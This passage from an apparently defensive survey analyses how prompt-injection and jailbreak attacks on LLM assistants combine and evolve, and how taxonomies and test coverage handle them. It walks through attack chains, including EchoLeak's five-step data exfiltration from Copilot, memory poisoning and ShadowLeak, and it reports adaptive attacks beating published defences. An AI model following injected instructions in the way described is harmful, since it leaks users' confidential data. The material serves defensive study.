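More recent evidence comes from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that sells a guardrail, a small model that screens the inputs and outputs of a larger one. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 kinds of threat required an update to the guardrail between April and June 2026. An automated system generated training data for each threat and retrained the guardrail, usually in 16 to 24 hours. This worked for 14 of the threats and failed for an attack in a language with little training data.

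Ming and colleagues describe six of the threats in detail. Three had a new form: requests in classical Chinese, role play, and requests disguised as mathematics. The other three had new content: misinformation about territorial sovereignty, misinformation about physical harm, and help with gambling. In a taxonomy, a new form affects the categories for techniques, while new content affects the categories for harms or goals. A rival detection system that looked for unusual inputs never responded to either type of misinformation, because the text looked ordinary.

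The retraining results also give some support to separate categories for separate techniques. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that were correct, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Test | Original guardrail | After training on classical Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese, from Sangfor's traffic | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Classical Chinese, from a published attack | 74.8 | 94.0 |
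| Disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 57.4 |

The guardrail generalised to other variants of the same technique but not to the mathematical technique. If the same defence should work against every attack in a category, these two techniques belong in separate categories.

The fifteen threats found in about two months were new to this guardrail, but not necessarily new to the world. Role play was already common in the jailbreaks of 2023. Several of the researchers work for Sangfor, they counted only threats that had got past the product, and the traffic was overwhelmingly single-turn. The figure better reflects how often one company finds gaps in its defences than how often attackers invent techniques.

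On the public web, the volume of attacks has changed more clearly than their methods. Google searched Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, for prompt injections. According to SecurityWeek, malicious attempts increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but none was particularly sophisticated. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint, a security company, found the same templates on several websites, which suggests that attackers share tools. Attacks are hard to count accurately because many of the texts that Google's early searches flagged were articles and research papers about prompt injection.

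### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses attacks fixed in advance, while an adaptive test lets the attacker respond to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

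Two of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks succeeded against them as rarely as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate was 2% for static attacks and 96% for adaptive ones.

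Two other defenses did somewhat better. PIGuard, a filter, let through 71% of adaptive attacks. MELON, which runs a model twice and compares its actions, let through 76%, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, at least one participant succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. This does not mean that a typical participant beat the search.

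The researchers tested different defences on different benchmarks, so the rates cannot be used to rank the defences. They also gave the attackers ample computing power, so the results show that the defences can be broken but do not measure how often ordinary attackers would break them.

For the defences that change the prompt, the researchers found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the defence and without it. The attackers had found new variants of familiar techniques, which a taxonomy can record as examples. An informed attacker's attack on MELON was closer to a new technique, because it behaved differently in the two runs. A test set that covers every category in a taxonomy can therefore still make a system look more secure than it is if the set contains only old variants.

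### Follow-ups in 2026

Later work has mostly confirmed the gap between static and adaptive tests, though its size varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, among others, with a small model, Qwen3-4B. Static attacks had low success rates, but adaptive attacks reached up to 50.0%. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks beat all eight defences tested more than half the time. The paper attributes such results to attackers who can see a model's gradients or decision boundary. This access cannot be the whole explanation, because Nasr and colleagues' human participants succeeded with limited information.

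*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks designed to make models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, software can search an answer for a known secret more easily than it can judge whether an agent should send an email. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test for defences that control an agent's actions from outside the model, and describes their resistance to strong adaptive attacks as unknown.

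A failed adaptive attack is weak evidence of security. *RAISED* (2026) tests a defence for agents against an automated attacker that learns from its successes. In most configurations the attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper concludes that this does not show robustness and limits its claims to static attacks.

Stronger attackers can also revive a problem that seemed solved. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that the early static attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. By autumn 2026, attacks from a public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But those attacks were reused from the competition, not developed against these models, so this test was also close to static.

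Kurakin and colleagues used groups of cooperating AI agents to attack models in 100 scenarios. Even the most robust models sometimes followed injected instructions, and every model was less resistant to more capable attackers. An unchanged defence can therefore become less effective over time as attackers improve. The injected instructions asked for harmless, unrelated actions, and the researchers had switched off Gemini's external protections, so the results do not show how often real attacks would cause damage.

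### Is change gradual or abrupt?

The best evidence that attacks change gradually is that Piet and colleagues' detector could learn from its own labels. If each month's jailbreaks had looked entirely new, the detector's errors would have accumulated.

But the dataset makes this result more likely. Most of its jailbreaks are repetitions of 76 texts with different requests attached, so a detector that recognises a text once will probably recognise it again. The researchers also found some of the other jailbreaks by searching for phrases common in known ones. The result is evidence that widely shared jailbreaks changed gradually in 2023, but it is little evidence about attacks that people keep private or write for one target.

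The evidence for abrupt change also has weaknesses. The retrained detector caught few GCG and AutoDAN attacks, but Piet and colleagues note that these are expensive to run and less common in practice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that one guardrail's accuracy fell from 64.8% on public benchmarks to 24.1% on new prompts. The smallest drop among the guardrails tested was 6.5 points. Some of the public prompts may have been in the guardrails' training data, which would have inflated the benchmark scores.

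Both patterns can occur in the same population of attacks. *HiGraph* (2025), a study of Android malware, found that most families kept nearly the same structure from year to year, while a few changed sharply around 2019 and 2020. Jailbreaks may also change in both ways, slowly among the popular ones and suddenly when someone finds a new technique or targets a particular defence.

Piet and colleagues' two systems suit these two patterns and worked well together. Of the jailbreaks the retrained detector missed, 57% had produced harmful answers, and active monitoring could catch three-quarters of those. Measuring how quickly people adapt outside the laboratory would require data on the same attackers before and after a defence changes, which neither Piet and colleagues nor Sangfor provide.

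## Why do fixed categories fail on such attacks?

A fixed scheme puts each attack in exactly one category and keeps the same list of categories over time. The argument that such schemes fail on attacks that combine and change has four premises:

- A composite attack fits several categories, so a rule that allows only one forces an arbitrary choice.
- Giving every combination its own category makes the list far too long.
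- Testers who work through the categories one at a time leave combinations untested.
- People draw categories around the attacks they know, so the boundaries go out of date.

The evidence is strongest for the arbitrary choice and the gaps in testing. The number of possible combinations matters less in practice than one would expect from the arithmetic. How quickly categories become outdated depends on how broad they are.

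### EchoLeak under three schemes

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. Its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, pieced the attack together from public accounts. It had five main steps:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. They read like ordinary business text, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injections lets them through.
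2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential data into a web address in its answer, in a format that the output filter fails to remove.
4. The address is that of an image, so the employee's software tries to load it without waiting for a click.
5. The software blocks images from unknown sites, so the attacker routes the request through a Microsoft service that it trusts. The service passes the data on to the attacker.

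The email also told Copilot not to mention it. Aim Security discovered the flaw and reported it privately. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft fixed the service and reported no known attacks on customers.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation, publishes a list of the ten main security risks for applications built on language models. If EchoLeak can have only one label from this list, the natural choice is prompt injection. Reddy and Gujral instead labelled each part of the attack, using the 2023 list:

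| Part of the attack | OWASP category |
|---|---|
| Email with hidden instructions | Prompt injection |
| Copilot retrieves the email | Excessive agency |
| Link in the answer | Insecure output handling |
| Image that loads by itself | Sensitive information disclosure |
| Request through a trusted service | Insecure output handling; sensitive information disclosure |
| Instruction not to mention the email | Overreliance, insecure output handling, or both |

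The attack therefore touches five of the ten categories. The label "prompt injection" describes only how the attack gets in, not how the data gets out. A developer who sees only that label might improve the filter on incoming email but leave image loading unchanged. OWASP also has a separate list for AI agents, which includes "agent goal hijack". Fidelis Security, a vendor, calls EchoLeak the clearest example of that category.

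In the NIST taxonomy, EchoLeak is an indirect prompt injection against privacy. Its two narrower privacy entries each fit part of the attack. "Compromising connected resources" covers leaks from private sources that the model can read, which matches the stolen data. "Leaking information from user interactions" mostly concerns persuading users to reveal something, but its description mentions image loading as a way to get data out. The NIST label identifies the attacker's goal but omits the web weaknesses that made the theft possible, which the taxonomy leaves to conventional cybersecurity. Vassilev and colleagues also mention a "blend of integrity and privacy attacks", in which the attacker has the model gather information and then leak it, but they don't give the blend its own entry.

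MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, sorts techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's purpose at a given point, and one attack can have several labels. EchoLeak could have one label for getting instructions into Copilot, another for collecting the data and another for sending it out. These labels would record how the attack began and how it ended, but it takes a written account of the case to show that each step depended on the one before and which of Microsoft's safeguards failed.

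Two other attacks fall under the same main NIST category as EchoLeak but require different defenses. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 attack on the same Copilot product, which put stolen data into a link and relied on the user to click it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent in which the agent itself sent the data out from the provider's servers. Avoiding suspicious links would have protected an employee from the 2024 attack but not from EchoLeak. Stricter rules on what the employee's browser may load could have stopped EchoLeak, but they would not affect ShadowLeak, because its request did not come from the browser.

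### Categories that answer different questions

Choosing one label is hard partly because the categories describe different kinds of things. "Privacy" is a goal, "indirect" is a route and "insecure output handling" is a weakness in the software. EchoLeak has all three properties, and because they are not alternatives to one another, it has no single correct label.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, measured how common this mixing is. They collected 1,488 categories from 44 taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes for prompt injection and jailbreaks. Of these, 779 concern how the attacker builds the text, for example by encoding it or claiming authority. The other 709 (48%) concern something else, such as the attacker's goal or the delivery channel. Two reports that describe the same facts may therefore label an attack differently because they use different schemes.

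Damianakis and Psounis did the sorting themselves, using their own taxonomy as the standard, and schemes with long lists count for more in the totals. Most of the 29 schemes they tabulate let an attack have several categories or combine several properties, so strict exclusivity is less common among existing schemes than its critics might suggest. But people must still choose a category arbitrarily when an incident form or a chart has room for only one label.

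The PIAtlas taxonomy classifies only how the text of an attack is constructed. It puts EchoLeak in two of its six classes. The wording that slips past the filter counts as instruction manipulation, and the false excuse about compliance counts as social engineering. The taxonomy doesn't cover the image and the trusted service used to get the data out. Allowing several labels on one axis therefore solves part of the problem, but an analyst still needs other axes to record how the data got out.

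### The dominant-mechanism rule

A scheme can keep one category per attack by choosing whichever mechanism matters most. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, use this rule for jailbreaks. (Both titles begin with "SoK", for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey.) They sort 34 published attack methods into seven types:

- Logprob: the attacker uses signals from the model, such as probabilities or gradients, to choose inputs.
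- Shuffle: the attacker makes small changes to the text, such as reordering it or adding spaces.
- LLM: another language model writes or refines the prompts.
- Multi-round: the attacker steers the model over several turns.
- Flaw: the attack exploits a specific weakness, such as poor handling of some languages.
- Strategy: a person designs a persuasive or misleading framing.
- Template: the attacker starts from complete prompts and produces many variations.

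Suppose one language model writes a persuasive story and tells it to another over several turns. This attack fits the LLM, strategy and multi-round types, because they describe who writes the prompts, what the prompts say and how many turns the attack takes. Fixed categories can also separate similar attacks. CodeAttacker disguises a request as code, and CipherChat disguises one with a cipher. Xu and colleagues put CodeAttacker under strategy and CipherChat under flaw, whereas PIAtlas treats both code and ciphers as obfuscation.

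The rule includes no test for which mechanism dominates. One possible test is to remove each technique in turn and see whether the attack still works. The classifier from earlier changes its answer only if an attack lowers its score by more than 1.0. If one technique lowers the score by 1.1 and another by 0.1, the first is enough by itself and clearly dominates. If they lower it by 0.6 and 0.7, removing either makes the attack fail, and calling the 0.7 technique dominant would hide that the attacker needs both. Which technique dominates can also depend on the target, because a model may resist one technique better than another.

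Even so, the rule is useful in a survey because each method appears only once, which makes it easy to find and lets the totals add up. Published methods also tend to have one main idea, so they are easier to classify than attacks in a log. Xu and colleagues record other properties alongside the type, including the attacker's access to the model and whether the attack needs feedback, so their full table keeps some of the information that the label leaves out.

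The totals still depend on the rule that each method counts towards only one type. Xu and colleagues conclude that logprob, strategy and LLM attacks dominate the field, and these types account for 23 of the 34 methods. If a method could count towards every type it fits, the ranking might change.

### How many combinations are there?

A taxonomy that gives every combination of n techniques its own category needs 2ⁿ − 1 categories, because each technique is either present or absent and the empty set is left out. That is 63 categories for the six classes of PIAtlas and about 17 billion for its 34 techniques. Recording order adds more, since the six classes can form 1,956 sequences even if each appears at most once.

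Real attacks use a tiny fraction of these combinations. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks and found 631 different sets of labels. A list of 631 categories would be tedious to use, and new data would probably make it longer, whereas labelling the techniques separately takes only 34 terms.

The objection that attackers use few combinations has some force at the coarser level of classes. In these templates, 38.3% used a single class, 77% used one or two, and none used more than five. A list of 21 categories, made up of the six single classes and 15 pairs, would therefore cover 77% of the templates. Damianakis and Psounis also examined 13 publicly disclosed incidents, and none needed more than three classes.

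However, 13 incidents are a small sample, mostly from systems connected to tools, and there are not many more to study. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP ranked prompt injection first again in 2026 even though relatively few incidents have been recorded. The class counts also leave out delivery. Damianakis and Psounis say that delivery was the trick that mattered in many of the incidents, so including it would increase the number of combinations.

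Attackers who face a defence also combine more. LLMail-Inject was a public competition in which people revised their attacks against a defended email assistant. Damianakis and Psounis labelled a sample of 4,000 templates from it:

| Class | Share of benchmark templates | Share of competition templates |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing (imitating a trusted format) | 35% | 76% |
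| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion (dictating the form of the answer) | 8% | 12% |

Each column sums to the average number of classes per template, which is 1.9 in the benchmarks and 3.3 in the competition. A list of 21 categories that stops at pairs would therefore fit the competition poorly. The figures describe what people tried rather than what worked, since only about 2% of distinct competition submissions achieved their goal. One competition with one kind of assistant also may not be typical. Still, the figures are a reason not to rely on the combinations in existing benchmarks to predict what an attacker will do next.

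### Combinations that nobody tests

A set of tests can include every category and still miss attacks that combine them. One documented attack on Copilot's long-term memory was hidden in a document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised the document correctly and asked whether the summary was helpful, and the user's reply caused Copilot to store a malicious rule that affected later conversations. A defence that restricts what untrusted documents can do may handle an ordinary injection. But Copilot may treat a rule as trusted once it is in memory, so the defence also has to control what enters the memory.

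Chang and colleagues, who describe this case, measured which combinations of properties existing tests contain. They classified the indirect prompt injections in nine benchmarks by nine binary properties, such as whether the user can see the text and whether the attack waits for a condition.

Nine properties with two values each form 36 pairs and 144 combinations of values. Of these combinations, 19 (13.2%) appeared in no benchmark. Most of the gaps combine two less common values, such as attacks that are hidden, conditional or split across inputs, or that alter the agent's memory. Each pair of properties has one such combination, and 15 of these 36 (41.7%) were untested, compared with 4 of the other 108 (3.7%).

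A large benchmark can still be narrow. LLMail-Inject contains 208,095 distinct attacks, but its four scenarios fix the attacker's goal. The figure of 19 also understates the gaps for most evaluations, because it counts a combination as tested if any of the nine benchmarks contained it. Developers who test a defence on only one or two benchmarks cover far fewer combinations. Even tests that cover every pair of properties may miss combinations of three or more, since the nine properties have 512 complete combinations.

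### An experiment with 40 attacks

An untested combination matters only if attacks that use it behave differently. Chang and colleagues ran a small experiment to see whether they do. They took all 40 user tasks from the office-work part of AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, and picked one attack at random for each. They then had a language model rewrite each attack to have three properties at once:

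- It acts only if a condition holds.
- It concerns the same topic as the user's task.
- It changes the content of the agent's work, such as an amount or a recipient, and leaves the sequence of actions alone.

The generator produced an acceptable variant on the first attempt for 35 of the 40 cases and within three attempts for the rest.

The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna, first with no added defence and then with each of four defences. MELON compares the agent's behaviour in two runs. DeBERTa is a small classifier that looks for injections, while PromptArmor uses a language model to find and remove them. CaMeL separates planning from the handling of untrusted data and enforces rules on the agent's actions. Chang and colleagues also tested MetaSecAlign, a separate model trained to resist injections.

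| Configuration | Original attacks that succeeded | Rewritten attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0 of 40 | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
| MELON | 0 of 40 | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| MetaSecAlign | 0 of 40 | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
| DeBERTa | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| PromptArmor | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| CaMeL | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

All six configurations blocked every original attack. They differed on the rewritten attacks and in task utility, the share of user tasks that the agent still completed while under attack. PromptArmor and DeBERTa let through the same number of attacks, but utility was 90% with PromptArmor and 40% with DeBERTa. CaMeL let through the fewest attacks, but the agent completed only 27.5% of user tasks. Some of CaMeL's security may come from the agent completing fewer tasks of any kind, including the attacker's.

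MELON may have done poorly because it hides the user's task from the agent in one of its two runs. An injected instruction that acts only when the user makes a particular request may do nothing in that run, and comparing the two runs then misses it.

With only 40 cases, the numbers are imprecise. Seven successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 33%, and the results with MELON and with no defence differ by a single case. Chang and colleagues also chose GPT-5.6-Luna partly because it resisted all the original attacks, so its 0% score on them was a condition of the experiment. However, MetaSecAlign, a different model, shows the same jump.

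A larger weakness is that all three properties changed together. One of them might account for the whole effect, or the rewriting itself might have contributed. To show that the combination matters, researchers would have to test variants that change each property alone and each pair, along with variants that reword the attack but keep its original properties. The experiment does establish that a perfect score on 40 benchmark attacks did not carry over to 40 attacks on the same tasks with different properties, a narrower result that is still useful to testers.

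### Which categories age?

Categories tied closely to particular examples go out of date fastest. In OWASP's 2023 list, the code LLM02 meant insecure output handling. According to SC Media, the 2026 list ranks sensitive information disclosure second and improper output handling last, and no longer includes overreliance. An incident record that gives the code without the year is therefore ambiguous. OWASP (2026) maps its new list to NIST, MITRE ATLAS and other frameworks, which helps people translate between them.

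Schemes can also lack a category for something attackers do often. Structural spoofing was common in the competition, but Damianakis and Psounis found a category for it in only 8 of the 29 schemes they tabulate. MITRE ATLAS has one, but NIST and OWASP do not. HackAPrompt's 2023 list of 29 techniques, also among those tabulated, has no class for social engineering.

Categories based on broad mechanisms last longer. An attacker can claim to be a manager, a doctor or a police officer, and all three are claims of authority. PIAtlas has six classes, and Damianakis and Psounis report that none of the 1,488 categories they examined required a seventh. Some attacks that seemed new also fitted the six. For example, they classify an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation as social engineering, because it builds on the model's earlier commitments.

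PIAtlas is this stable partly because its definition excludes delivery, so a new delivery route doesn't require a new category. It treats poisoned tool descriptions and injections that persist in memory as familiar text in a new channel. That is reasonable for studying wording, but a defender has to protect the channel too. Broad categories also give defenders less guidance on what to do, the trade-off Howard and Longstaff described when they objected to sorting attacks by result alone.

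### Which uses suffer?

Reporting suffers least when fixed categories fail. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls EchoLeak an "extended variant" of attacks already seen in a dozen products, which is probably enough for a warning. By calling it a "zero-click" attack, Fortune (2025) told readers that avoiding suspicious links would not protect them.

Fixed categories can also make statistics unreliable when an attack fits more than one of them. If one team files ten incidents resembling EchoLeak under prompt injection and another files them under output handling, the first reports ten injections and the second reports none. Agreeing on a rule, even an arbitrary one, would make their totals match, but people can still reach different results under shared rules. Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability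 Database scored it at 7.5 on the same scale, although both described a flaw that an attacker could exploit over a network without any action by the user.

In threat modelling, fixed categories are adequate for ruling out attacks that a system gives no opening to, but they are worse at finding dangerous combinations. A team that reviewed Copilot's email access, file access and image display separately could have found each one acceptable. Willison looks for a combination of three conditions, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out.

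Test coverage suffers most, because a report that every category has been tested gives no hint of the missing combinations.

Matching defences to attacks is also harder when attacks in the same category need different defences, as EchoLeak and ShadowLeak do. Reddy and Gujral list eight defences for EchoLeak alone and mark which steps of the attack each should stop. Keeping outside text separate from trusted text should help against the hidden instructions but not against the automatic leak at the end, which strict limits on the sites a browser may contact should stop. These are expectations, since Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments. They still show why a defender needs to know an attack's steps as well as its label, because blocking the leak at the browser would have kept the data in even with the prompt injection still working.

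## What must a taxonomy of combining and changing attacks provide?

Each failure of fixed categories suggests something that a better taxonomy would need:

| Failure | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Teams can file EchoLeak by the email that began it or by the leak that ended it | A stated unit of classification |
| "Privacy", "indirect" and "insecure output handling" compete for one label | Axes that each answer a single question |
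| One label hides the steps of an attack | Several labels per attack, with the order of the steps and their dependence on one another |
| Categories tied to particular examples go out of date | Levels, so that a mutation changes only the lower ones |
| The code LLM02 had different meanings in different years | Rules for adding, merging and renaming categories |
| Two surveys put the same code and cipher disguises in different categories | Tested agreement between labellers |
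| Test sets include every category but miss combinations | A measure of coverage that counts combinations |
| EchoLeak and ShadowLeak share a category but need different defences | A link from categories to defences |

### The unit and the axes

Chang and colleagues label the complete input to a session: the injected instruction, the task the user authorised, and the relevant facts about the system. Suppose a document contains an instruction to send a finished report to a certain address. If the user asked only for a summary, an agent that sends the report has followed an injection. If the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the same instruction is legitimate. Attack texts collected without their tasks and systems therefore can't be given all nine of Chang and colleagues' labels.

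The choice of unit can also change a label. The benchmark Trojan Hippo contains attacks that plant an instruction in one session and act on it when the user makes a related request in a later one. Chang and colleagues label these attacks off-topic because they label the session in which the instruction arrives. A label for the whole campaign would be on-topic, since each attack concerns the user's topic by the time it acts. A taxonomy of attacks that extend over time therefore needs units of several sizes, such as the component, the session and the campaign, and a rule for which labels belong to which unit.

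A taxonomy must also label attacks by either what the attacker intended or what happened. Chang and colleagues label them by intention, so an attack's label stays the same from run to run. An attack designed to leave the user's task intact is still labeled that way even if a weak model fails at the task.

A taxonomy needs separate axes for two properties if each can change while the other stays the same. Visibility and readability are two such properties. An instruction in a web page's hidden comments is invisible to the user but easy to read once revealed, while an encoded instruction in the body of the page is visible but unreadable.

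### Exclusive components instead of exclusive attacks

*A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) defines a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, or axes. Each dimension has at least two characteristics, which must be mutually exclusive and exhaustive so that every object has exactly one of them.

A composite attack breaks this definition as soon as "technique" is a dimension. An attack that claims authority and encodes its text has two values there. There are three ways to repair the scheme:

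- Make every combination a characteristic. This restores exclusivity but can make the list of categories far too long.
- Make every technique a yes/no dimension. Each attack then has one value per dimension, but the 34 techniques in PIAtlas would need 34 dimensions. Nickerson and colleagues suggest seven, plus or minus two, as a possible limit.
- Classify the components of an attack instead of the whole attack. Each component has one technique, and the attack has as many labels as its components need.

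Damianakis and Psounis use the third approach. They assign a class to each span, the shortest stretch of text that changes one of six things: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason to comply, the situation, or the form of the answer. One attack in AgentDojo puts a message inside a tag that presents it as a notice to the model, attributes it to the user in prose, and adds a step to the user's task. The attack combines three classes, one for each part: the tag is structural spoofing, the attribution is social engineering, and the extra step is instruction manipulation.

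When two definitions fit the same words, the labeller asks which of the six things the words change. For example, a claim of authority made through a fake system tag is structural spoofing, because the tag changes the apparent source of the text. The same claim in ordinary prose is social engineering, because it gives a reason to comply. This test is easier to apply than a dominant-mechanism rule because the labeller compares definitions for one phrase without weighing the parts of an attack against each other.

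Obfuscation is an exception to exclusivity. Encoding a claim of authority rewrites the words that make the claim, so the same span belongs to two classes. A stricter scheme could put obfuscation on its own axis, giving each span one of five mechanisms and either a plain or a disguised form. Exclusivity would then hold for every span, but labellers would have to make two decisions about each one.

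### Order and dependence

A set of labels has no order, so two attacks that use the same techniques in different orders get the same labels. Suppose technique A plants a lasting rule in an assistant's memory and technique B makes the assistant send an invoice to the attacker. In "A then B", the rule causes the assistant to send out invoices in later conversations, and a check on what enters the memory would prevent the loss. In "B then A", the assistant sends the invoice first and then stores a rule to keep quiet about it, so the same check comes too late to protect the invoice.

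A set of k labels doesn't record which of the k! possible orders the techniques came in. The median benchmark template that Damianakis and Psounis labelled has three techniques, so six orders are possible. Order often doesn't matter when techniques sit side by side in one message, as most of those in their data do. They label each turn of a conversation separately, and their taxonomy doesn't cover how the turns are structured. Chang and colleagues record whether an attack is split across inputs, but not which input has to come first.

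An ordered list of an attack's steps doesn't show which steps depend on earlier ones. If an agent forwards an email and then deletes a file, the deletion comes second but might have worked alone. An analyst can record dependence by drawing an arrow from each step to any step that needs it. Suppose step C needs both A and B, but A and B don't need each other. The analyst draws arrows from A to C and from B to C, and A and B can happen in either order. Blocking either one stops C. But if C needs only one of the two, blocking A alone doesn't stop it, so the record must also show whether C needs both steps or only one.

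### Levels and revision

PIAtlas has three levels: six classes, 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. A user who moves a request from a novel to a play changes the sub-technique at most. Replacing a claim of authority with a claim of urgency changes the technique but stays within the social engineering class. Encoding the request adds another class to the attack. Analysts can therefore keep counting attacks by class as the attacks mutate over the years, and use the lower levels to record the details.

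The categories will still need revision. *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) lists the possible operations, which are adding, renaming, reordering, splitting, merging or deleting an element, and moving it up or down a level. It recommends documenting the changes made in each round. Users of an attack taxonomy also need dated versions, a table that converts old labels into new ones, and stated conditions for making a change.

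If the editors merge two categories, such as "encoding" and "translation", software can convert every old label, but if they split a category, somebody has to review each old attack to decide which new category it belongs to. Damianakis and Psounis make that review easier by storing the words that justify each label.

### Agreement between labellers

In the PIAtlas study, a language model assigned the labels, and the first author labelled 300 of the same records without seeing the model's answers. The F1 score between the two sets of labels was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, where 1 means identical labels.

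The baseline for these scores is well above zero, because about 99% of the templates contain instruction manipulation. The benchmark templates have 1.9 classes on average, so a labeller who assigned only instruction manipulation to every template, without reading any, would score about 2 × 0.99 / (1 + 1.9) = 0.68. Chance-corrected agreement for each class would be more informative.

The human labeller had also helped devise the taxonomy, so the test shows that a model can reproduce one expert's reading of the categories. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that a single annotator can't show whether different people would agree.

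Chang and colleagues compared automatic labels with human ones for 1,049 attacks. Agreement was perfect on whether an attack was split or encoded, because fixed rules assigned those labels. It was harder to label whether an attack was on the user's topic. They counted booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, though both are travel. They suggest that what counts as the same topic could be defined separately for each application. That would probably improve agreement among people working on one application, but it would make the figures harder to compare across applications.

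### Measuring coverage

The scheme of Chang and colleagues has nine yes/no properties, which give 512 configurations but only 144 pairwise combinations of values. Each test sets all nine properties, so it covers 36 of these combinations at once. Testers can therefore use a covering array, a set of tests in which every pair of properties takes every combination of values at least once, instead of testing all 512 configurations.

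Three properties need only four tests:

| Test | Hidden | Conditional | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no, so the four tests cover all 12 pairwise combinations. But they cover only four of the eight complete configurations, and none of them includes an attack that is hidden, conditional and split at the same time.

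Reversing every answer produces another four tests. These also cover every pair but, unlike the first four, include an attack with all three properties. The two sets have no test in common, yet both have 100% pairwise coverage, so the score doesn't show which triples a set contains.

Six tests are enough for all nine properties, provided that every configuration in them is feasible:

| Property | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
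|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comes from a trusted source | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Split across inputs | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Hidden from the user | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Needs decoding | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Conditional | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Alters the agent's lasting state | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| On the user's topic | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
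| Changes content only | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Preserves the user's task | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

Test 1 sets every property to "no", which covers no–no for every pair. Each property is "yes" in three of the other five tests, and no two properties have the same three. Any two groups of three from five tests overlap, which covers yes–yes. Because the groups differ, each also contains a test that the other lacks, which covers yes–no and no–yes. Five tests give ten different groups of three, so the method works for up to ten properties.

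How good these six tests look depends on what the measure counts:

| Measure | Covered |
|---|---|
| Single values | 18 of 18 (100%) |
| Pairs of values | 144 of 144 (100%) |
| Triples of values | 462 of 672 (69%) |
| Complete configurations | 6 of 512 (1.2%) |

None of the six attacks is conditional, on-topic and content-only at once. Chang and colleagues gave their rewritten attacks all three properties, and some of them succeeded where the originals had all failed. A tester could run the whole array and report full pairwise coverage without ever trying this combination. Covering every triple would take at least eight tests, since three yes/no properties have eight combinations.

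Which attacks are possible depends on the system. Chang and colleagues built an example of each of the 512 configurations by hand for an email assistant, so all of them seem possible there. If an assistant has no lasting memory or other state to alter, 16 of the 144 pairwise combinations can't occur. A test set that covered the other 128 would score only 89% if the tester still divided by 144.

One property can also prevent a test from checking the others. If the model can't decode an encoded instruction, tests 2, 4 and 6 fail for that reason alone. Only test 2 pairs "on the user's topic" with "changes content only", so testers would learn nothing about that pair. They can reduce this problem by first checking that each attack works on an undefended or weaker system.

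Finally, coverage measures the variety of the tests, not their strength. If attacks with some configuration succeed 10% of the time, a single attempt misses the weakness 90% of the time. Each configuration therefore needs several variants, including adaptive ones. Chang and colleagues point out that testers can easily make variants by encoding existing attacks, whereas conditional attacks, split attacks and attacks on memory usually require changes to the benchmark or the agent's environment.

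### Linking categories to defences

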